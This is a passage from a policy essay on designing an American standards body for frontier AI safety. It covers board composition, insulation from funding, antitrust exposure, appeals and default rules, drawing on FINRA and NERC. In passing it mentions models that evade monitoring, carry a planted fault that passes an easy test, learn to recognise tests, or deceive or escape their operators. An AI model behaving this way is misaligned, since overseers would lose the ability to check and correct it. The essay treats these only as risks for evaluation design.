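FINRA has thousands of members, while an American body for frontier AI might have about a dozen, and Thomas acknowledges that each of them would have outsized influence. He wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three, and developers to elect their representatives jointly so that no company has a seat of its own.

His method for choosing independent governors gives some of that power back to industry. A candidate would need majorities among both the industry governors and the sitting independents. On a board like FINRA's, with ten industry governors, five could block anyone they thought too strict. This requirement would help the board find people developers respect, but it could also exclude the critics most likely to challenge them.

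Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere competes with the three founders, so it has a commercial reason to complain, but its exclusion would be a real disadvantage if customers began to demand the Authority's approval.

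Thomas thinks safety rules would do little to keep new companies out, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. That is a good argument about the cost of testing, but it doesn't settle the question for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If a standard required developers to monitor every use of a model and shut off dangerous users, OpenAI could do this on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model couldn't, however much money it had, because the model runs on other people's computers.

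That might be a sound reason to restrict a very dangerous model. It also favours the founders' main business of selling access to models they keep on their own or their partners' servers. A board with no open-weight developers would struggle to persuade them that safety was the only motive. Hassabis would give the open-source community a voice on the board. Under Thomas's plan, companies deploying open-weight models would follow the public supervisor's rules without taking part in the industry body, so their closed-model rivals would at least not write those rules.

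FINRA's record has also drawn criticism. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply fully. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it is meant to protect. According to SLCG Economic Consulting, FINRA labelled no brokers "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk brokers, although SLCG identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved it. SLCG is not neutral, because it advises law firms that work on securities disputes, but it based its count on public records of complaints and disciplinary cases.

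Thomas replies that a few AI laboratories would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, among whom the fraudster Bernard Madoff could hide. But Madoff was a prominent former chairman of Nasdaq, and the SEC also missed his fraud despite repeated warnings. Having fewer companies to inspect helps only if the inspectors are willing to suspect prominent people.

### Cato's objection to copying FINRA

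An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that FINRA's history shows how hard it is to keep a self-regulator private. When Congress set up this system of self-regulation in 1934, the SEC was supposed to hold its powers in reserve. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared those powers to a loaded shotgun behind the door. Stock exchanges then failed to regulate themselves well enough, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review, change and enforce their rules.

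The Constitution also limits Congress's ability to give coercive power to a private group. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator that could block a release worth billions of dollars would presumably face similar limits. Any government review that Congress added to satisfy the courts would reduce the speed advantage of using a private body.

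This problem is much smaller for a body that only publishes tests and certifies auditors for companies that volunteer. The Authority could probably begin without constitutional difficulty, but it would face one if Congress later made the Authority's approval compulsory and left the companies in charge of it.

Cato instead proposes several specialised private bodies, each under an existing agency. A cybersecurity body might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and a body for biological risks might answer to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum level of testing for all of them. Public agencies would either keep the power to suspend a release or impose penalties, or have to review such decisions by the private bodies promptly before they took effect.

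Competition could encourage better tests, and no single group of developers would control every standard. But developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, as Lerner and Tirole's model of standards bodies predicts for companies with attractive products. The plan is also less suited to dangers such as a model deceiving its operators or escaping their control, which don't fall neatly within health or cybersecurity and which no existing agency has long experience of regulating.

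### Keeping the money away from the standards

In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept the FINRA model as a starting point but would separate its functions. Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, and Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer. The three compare developers paying for their own evaluation with the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They doubt that FINRA's public majority solves the problem, because the interests of supposedly public members can shift over time.

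They would therefore bar industry money from funding the people who define "safe" and "tested". Developers could pay for shared testing software and equipment, while institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. If a developer threatened to stop contributing because a proposed standard was too strict, the people writing it wouldn't lose their salaries. As its founders have described it, the Authority would both set standards and certify auditors, and perhaps also conduct tests.

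Under the proposal, developers would also promise money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally. Otherwise a company could keep paying its fees while refusing to let evaluators examine its most worrying model. The body would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, partly because other countries would be reluctant to accept the judgement of a purely American industry body.

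Their plan also has to deal with secrecy. A test could reveal how to build a weapon or break into a power grid, and an organisation with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. They propose a small group with security clearances that would pass on intelligence about threats without letting the government write the tests. Dual EC, a random-number standard that the NSA helped write and is widely believed to have backdoored, showed the risk of giving the government that role.

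Neutral funding would be hard to arrange because neither Congress nor philanthropists have promised it. Thomas suggests a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass it on to their customers. The charge would weaken any one developer's influence, but the money would still come from the industry, so it would not meet the condition that Nguyen and her colleagues set for the people who write the standards.

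### Antitrust law

Competitors who set rules together also risk breaking American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If five developers agree on a common test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, but each still decides when to release its own models, their agreement resembles ordinary standard-setting. If they instead agree that none of them will release a more capable model before July, they directly limit what customers can buy.

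A safety motive might not make the second agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected a defence based on the idea that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would make a similar argument, although they might be able to cite much graver and more specific risks.

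On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Similar public statements by several executives are fairly weak evidence of an agreement. A joint organisation with binding rules would make an agreement much easier to prove, and the plaintiffs would then argue about whether the agreement was reasonable.

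Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for its *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which information developers may exchange, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

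The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, the 2004 statute at issue in the NSS Labs lawsuit, also limits damages. If a qualifying standards body notifies the government of its work in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses from the body, not triple damages. A club of three developers that chose its own members would probably not qualify, because it would lack openness and balance.

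Even if the Authority qualified, this protection would not cover its members, because the statute excludes participating companies. If an unlawful standard cost a rival $50 million, the rival could recover at most that amount from the Authority but might win $150 million from Google or OpenAI. As the steel-conduit case showed, a company can be liable even if it followed all of the standards body's rules.

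Thomas wants Congress to create an explicit antitrust exception as part of a supervised system. Until then, he suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial cooperation for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The developers would submit their testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies could require compliance from companies seeking government contracts. This would restore public supervision without waiting for Congress, but a developer willing to give up federal business could still stay out.

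## Which procedures would protect a frontier AI safety standard

Past disputes over standards for encryption, file formats and electrical conduit suggest eight procedures that an American standards body for frontier AI could use to handle objections. No standards body in those disputes used all eight together, so any claim about how they would work for frontier AI is an inference from other fields.

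| Procedure | Failure it guards against | Case that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Seat caps, with an outside body assigning the categories | Developers and their partners fill a committee under different labels | Office Open XML |
| Funding that members cannot withdraw | A developer threatens to stop paying over a strict draft | FINRA's compulsory fees |
| A written answer to each objection | A majority ignores a real fault | Dual EC |
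| Consensus findings that show their reasoning | A chair declares an agreement that nobody can check | ML-KEM |
| Dissent printed with the standard | Users never learn of a known weakness | The note on Sender ID |
| Appeal to judges from outside the membership | Colleagues clear one another | The boiler inquiry at ASME |
| A deadline after which a public authority writes the rule | Opponents win by delaying | Do Not Track |
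| Scheduled review, with a bar on silent weakening | A standard goes out of date or loses force unnoticed | Sender ID's missed review |

### Seats and money

Seat caps are already common. The AARST Consortium on National Standards' *Standards Development Policies and Procedures* (2026), which governs committees that write radon standards, limits each interest category to a third of the seats. But a cap only works if members are placed in the right categories. ACCT (2025), which writes standards for zip lines and ropes courses, has applicants name their own category and disclose affiliations that might affect that classification.

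On a frontier AI committee, the label given to a member could decide whether a strict clause passes, so someone outside the committee should assign the labels. A regulator could assign them based on each member's financial ties to developers. An academic with a large grant from a developer might then lose a seat that few other people could fill.

A company could get round this by funding a member after the regulator had assigned the categories, a form of what Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift". The regulator would therefore need to check the categories every year and whenever a member took a new job or grant. Developers could also lobby the regulator, which may be easier than packing a committee.

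Funding raises a similar problem. Suppose three developers each pay $10 million a year towards a standards body's $30 million annual budget. A developer that dislikes a draft can threaten to withdraw a third of the budget. The threat would be much weaker if each developer had paid five years' contributions in advance into a fund that the members didn't control.

Companies would probably promise less money if they couldn't take it back, and the body would keep its income even if its work was poor. Companies could also threaten to stop funding the body again as the five years ran out, so their contributions should end in different years. A developer could still keep some leverage by guaranteeing only a small payment and supplying the rest as computing time and borrowed engineers, which it could withdraw at any time.

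### Reasons in writing

A duty to answer every objection could overwhelm a committee. Office Open XML drew thousands of comments, and an opponent can now use a language model to write thousands of differently worded objections in an afternoon. The committee should group the comments by argument and answer each argument once. American agencies do something similar when making regulations. Objectors would need a quick way to complain if the committee grouped a new argument with an old one.

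Committees can also abuse the duty by replying only that they have "considered" a point. In a useful reply, the committee says whether it accepts the objector's facts and, if it does, why the text should stay as it is.

A chair who declares consensus should publish the reasons, which the TLS chairs declined to do over ML-KEM. Writing them would take a few days, and naming the participants might deter an engineer who disagrees with their employer from objecting. A partisan chair could decide first and look for reasons afterwards, or describe the objections in their weakest form. Objectors should be able to correct the description of their argument before the chair publishes it.

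A dissent printed with the standard would reach many more people than one left in a mailing-list archive. It could be limited to 300 words, with the committee's reply beside it. However, a developer that doesn't want to comply could quote the dissent as an excuse, and a court might give less weight to a standard that experts had publicly doubted. Some members would probably also threaten to dissent to win concessions. But if the dissent warns that a test is too easy, a developer that relied on the test will find it harder to claim that nobody knew about the problem. Because many buyers see only the title of a standard, any certificate of compliance should also mention the dissent.

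### Judges from outside the membership

The power grid's self-regulatory organisation, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), offers a partial model for appeals. NERC is a nonprofit that writes mandatory reliability standards under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Its *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) requires staff to answer an appeal within 45 days. If the appellant is still dissatisfied, the case goes to a panel of five people who have no direct affiliation with anyone involved. The panel hears anyone directly and materially affected by the disputed action, and publishes its decision. It can send the matter back but cannot rewrite the standard.

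This panel would be too weak for AI in two respects. NERC's trustees appoint its members, although the trustees also adopt the standards. The panel also considers only procedure, so a researcher who had shown that a test was useless would still lose if the committee had given them a fair hearing. A panel for frontier AI could be allowed to judge whether the evidence supports the committee's claims about its test. It would then need members who understand the evidence, and they would be harder to find than experts on procedure.

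Appeals also cause delay, which doesn't affect everyone equally. If a developer appeals a clause as too strict, suspending it gives the developer what it wants until the case ends. If a researcher appeals a clause as too weak, there is usually no reason to suspend it, since a weak test is generally better than none. This may not hold where following the standard brings legal protection, as in Europe. The panel could leave the clause in force in both cases and exempt a company only if waiting would seriously harm it.

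### Why the default matters more than the threshold

A vote against a draft doesn't show what the voter wants instead. Under a 75% rule, researchers who think a test is too easy and developers who think it is too expensive are counted together as votes against the draft. If the draft fails and the law requires no test, the developers get what they wanted, but the researchers don't get even the easy test.

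The committee can tell these objections apart by asking every objector for replacement text. If a developer argues that a proposed test is not rigorous enough and that the committee should wait for better science, but offers replacement text with no test, the committee can treat the objection as one to strictness, even though it was worded as a complaint about weakness.

Political scientists call the outcome of a failed vote the reversion point. Suppose a draft would cost a developer $3 million for each release. If failure means no rule, the developer saves $3 million by voting no. If failure means a regulator's rule that costs $5 million, the developer saves $2 million by voting yes. Changing the reversion point can therefore give developers a reason to support the draft, while lowering the threshold from 75% to 67% only reduces how many of them the committee has to persuade.

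NERC's members tested such a default in the winter of 2024–25. After generators failed in several winter storms, FERC approved a standard in June 2024 on preparing power plants for extreme cold, but ordered NERC to revise it by 27 March 2025. The revision needed about 67% approval in a ballot of the industry and other interested parties. NERC (2025) announced on 10 January that the latest draft had won only 44.54%, about two points more than the previous draft. Under NERC's rules, no single interest category should be able to defeat a draft, so opposition was probably fairly broad.

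NERC already had a procedure for this situation. In 2010, FERC had told it to resolve the conflict between its standards process and its legal duty to carry out FERC's directives (FERC, *Order on Compliance Filing*, 2011). Under the resulting rule, NERC's trustees can send a failed draft back with instructions. The usual next steps, according to NERC, are a technical conference and a new ballot within 45 days.

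This time the trustees ordered a new draft and a 45-day public comment period. They then sent the standard to FERC without the voters' approval, as RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* (2025) reports. NERC filed it on 10 April. FERC approved it on 18 September in its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025), and the standard took effect on 1 October.

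The industry's no vote therefore delayed the revision by less than nine months. But the default did not produce an agreement, since most voters opposed the draft even though they presumably knew that the trustees could take over. They may have expected the trustees' version to be much the same, in which case they had little to lose by voting no. The case was also easier than a first AI standard would be, because an earlier version of the cold-weather rule was already in force.

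A default takes power away from everyone who votes, including people with good objections. FERC has also approved a separate rule that lets the trustees order a new standard on their own initiative if the usual process fails and the standard is essential for reliability. The drawback is clear from the title of JD Supra's article, *FERC Approves Potential Reduction of Stakeholder Input in Reliability Standard Development*. A regulator that wanted to write the rule itself could set a deadline that no committee could meet.

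Developers could also lobby for extensions or for a default they like. The European Commission could have prepared common specifications when its deadlines passed, but chose to wait. In the United States, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin 2026) argues that both officials and companies have strong incentives to speed AI up. Officials who dislike delay may write a default weaker than anything the committee would approve, which developers could then get by voting no. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, but a regulator doesn't have to follow polls. Congress could reduce the danger by setting a minimum in the statute and requiring the regulator to publish its default text before the committee starts work.

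### A testing clause under three rules

Suppose a committee of 15 is considering a clause that requires an outside evaluator to test each new model before release for attempts to evade monitoring. Three developers object to the test's $2 million cost. Two safety researchers object that the test is too easy, because a model with a planted fault passed it. The other ten members support the clause. No law requires such a test.

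Under rough consensus, the ten supporters don't settle the matter. The committee could answer the developers by comparing the test's cost with the harm it might prevent, and the chair could then proceed even if the developers still objected. The researchers have a faulty model that passed, so the committee has to change the test or explain why that result doesn't matter. If a harder test costs $3 million, the committee has to reconsider the developers' objection. This method is the most likely of the three to expose the flaw, but it has no deadline, and developers can release untested models while the argument continues.

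Under a 75% rule, the clause needs 12 votes. The result depends on what the members expect if it fails:

| If the clause fails | Developers | Researchers | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test, and the researchers think an easy test is worse than none | No | No | 10–5 (67%) | No test |
| No test, and the researchers think an easy test is better than none | No | Yes | 12–3 (80%) | Easy test |
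| A regulator's harder test, costing $4 million | Yes | No | 13–2 (87%) | Easy test |

Without a public default, the researchers may have to vote for a test that they have shown to be inadequate. A strict default removes the developers' reason to block the clause, but it also gives them a reason to pass the easy version before the regulator's test takes effect. The researchers would then prefer that the clause fail, but they can't block it unless two of the ten supporters join them.

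A default rule can therefore get a draft past objections that it is too strict without making it any stronger. The regulator could fix this by accepting the committee's test in place of its own only if the committee's test catches the planted fault. The committee would then have to adopt something like the $3 million version. The developers would still prefer that to the regulator's $4 million test, and the researchers would have no reason to oppose it, so all 15 members might vote yes.

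The example assumes that the regulator's test works and that the ten supporters don't change their minds. If the test were useless as well as expensive, the developers would be right to complain. This is another reason to publish the default early and let people try it.

### Models that change between meetings

A test may become useless within months, because developers have trained newer models on similar tasks or the models have learned to recognise it. Even the power industry has trouble keeping up with new risks. In *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase*, Mitchell (2026) describes NERC's process as lengthy and slow to respond, and reports that the trustees approved reforms in February. Before that, NERC (2025) gave its members options that included a permanent body of voters, outsourced drafting, and a notice-and-comment process for proposed standards.

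Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) propose an AI Audit Standards Board that would keep updating audit methods as the technology changes. A committee could combine this with ordinary standard-setting. It would fix the goal, such as detecting a certain kind of deception, and let a small technical panel replace individual test tasks within weeks. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate based on one benchmark soon goes out of date. They also want any such body to state plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

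Frequent changes make it easier to weaken a standard without anyone noticing. The panel could lower a pass mark, exempt a type of model, or answer a developer's question in a way that changes the requirement, as the boiler subcommittee's chairman did. Running the old and new versions on the same archived models would be a better check than comparing their wording, which would miss some of these changes. If six of 20 models fail the old test and only three fail the new one, the panel should have to announce that it has weakened the standard, give its reasons and get the committee's approval. Sometimes it will have good reasons, for example if the old test was failing safe models.

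The check could fail if a panel chose archived models that don't show the difference, or if developers refused to let anyone keep copies of their models. Frequent reviews would also wear out unpaid members faster than company staff.

The rules must make someone responsible for starting each review and specify what happens if the committee can't agree on a replacement standard. If the old standard lapses, a developer that wants no rule only has to wait. If it stays in force, developers may have to keep paying for a test that no longer detects anything, but that gives them a reason to help write a better one.

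### Evidence too dangerous to publish

An evaluator might discover that a model can guide someone through making a pathogen. The committee would need to know this to set a limit, but publishing the details could help people make the pathogen.

NERC has special procedures for standards based on confidential national security threats. Only people with security clearances and relevant expertise can draft the text. Companies that would have to comply can comment on the draft if their representatives have signed confidentiality agreements, and the drafters must respond. The voters see the proposed standard, but only the cleared drafters see the reasons for it.

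This protects the secret but makes an informed vote nearly impossible. It also lets the companies that would bear the cost comment, but gives no equivalent right to outsiders who might think the rule too weak. A frontier AI committee could improve on it by clearing some public-interest members to read the evidence. Those members could then say publicly whether the evidence justified the rule, without describing the evidence.

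Nguyen and colleagues would divide findings into three levels: public ratings, findings shared in confidence with the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want these levels set from the first day because secrecy tends to spread when its limits are undefined. Someone outside the company should decide what to withhold and set a date for reconsidering it, since a developer could label an embarrassing result as dangerous to hide it. Dual EC is a good reason not to leave the decision to an intelligence agency alone.

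### Experts and civil society

Many of the people who can test frontier models work for the companies that build them, so banning anyone with a connection to a developer would leave many seats empty. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in return for public service, like those intelligence agencies offer, stable careers for evaluators, and conflict-of-interest rules to keep evaluation from becoming a route to a job at a developer. In the meantime, developers could lend engineers to build shared testing tools, though it would be safer not to let those engineers set the pass marks.

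Training new experts will take years, and public-interest groups need time and money to take part even when they have a seat. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) draws on interviews with a small number of experts, most of them involved in JTC 21. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented European trade unions, estimated that work on each standard takes two to ten hours a month and can last five years in a new field such as AI. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, the consumer body, recalled that some national consumer groups lost their good standing because they missed meetings.

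In one case, six years of ANEC's contributions changed a single line of a standard. That may not show bias, because David Filip, who led an ISO working group, said that even engineers from industry are lucky to see one to three lines survive. Giovannini's account of a standard on how hot household appliances may get is more worrying. ANEC had evidence from burns hospitals that the existing temperatures were unsafe, but industry representatives preferred to keep them, and Giovannini believed they did so because safer materials cost more.

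The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed three ways to help. The EU now funds four kinds of organisation and could add others, such as groups concerned with privacy or education. It could also give more grants to individual experts, and pay for a central hub that trains newcomers, follows every draft, and collects comments from groups that can't attend. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public-interest groups and set aside money to study effects on rights such as privacy.

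Paying public-interest members needn't take large sums. A committee with five such seats would spend $5 million a year if it paid each holder the $1 million that Thomas estimates for an experienced AI engineer. Companies could respond by setting up friendly charities to claim the seats, so the body that assigns the interest categories would also need to check who funds the charities. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* treats experts' freedom from vested interests and the breadth of their expertise as separate tests of a standards body's legitimacy. Reserved seats can largely meet the test of breadth even if their holders aren't independent.

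One objection to these proposals is that they would slow the process down. Filip agreed that a more inclusive group takes longer to reach consensus, but thought the result was worth it, partly because people left out of a standard are more likely to attack it later. Delay is more harmful for frontier AI, since developers may release several models in the extra time. A deadline, with a strict default if the group misses it, would limit that harm.

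The shortage of expertise is harder to fix. Giovannini once asked a coalition of 15 civil-society groups specialising in AI policy how to reword ambiguous requirements in the AI Act, and none of them replied. Saint-Aubin thought that even with more money, unions would struggle to find people willing to do the work. Adam Leon Smith, a British delegate, found outside participants useful when they knew the subject. He would welcome an expert on homelessness in a group writing a banking standard, but not necessarily one on voting rights. A frontier AI committee could likewise recruit biosecurity researchers, hospital safety officers or accident investigators, who know a lot about preventing harm even if they have never trained a model.

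James Davenport, another British delegate, doubted that civil society could help with the most political questions. One such question is whether a shortlist produced by hiring software should contain equal numbers of men and women or match the pool of applicants. No British or EU law settled this, and Davenport thought it unreasonable to expect a standards committee to do so. A frontier AI committee would face the same difficulty if it had to decide how large a risk of catastrophe is acceptable. It could work out how to measure the risk and report how uncertain the measurement is, but elected legislators have a much better claim to set the limit.
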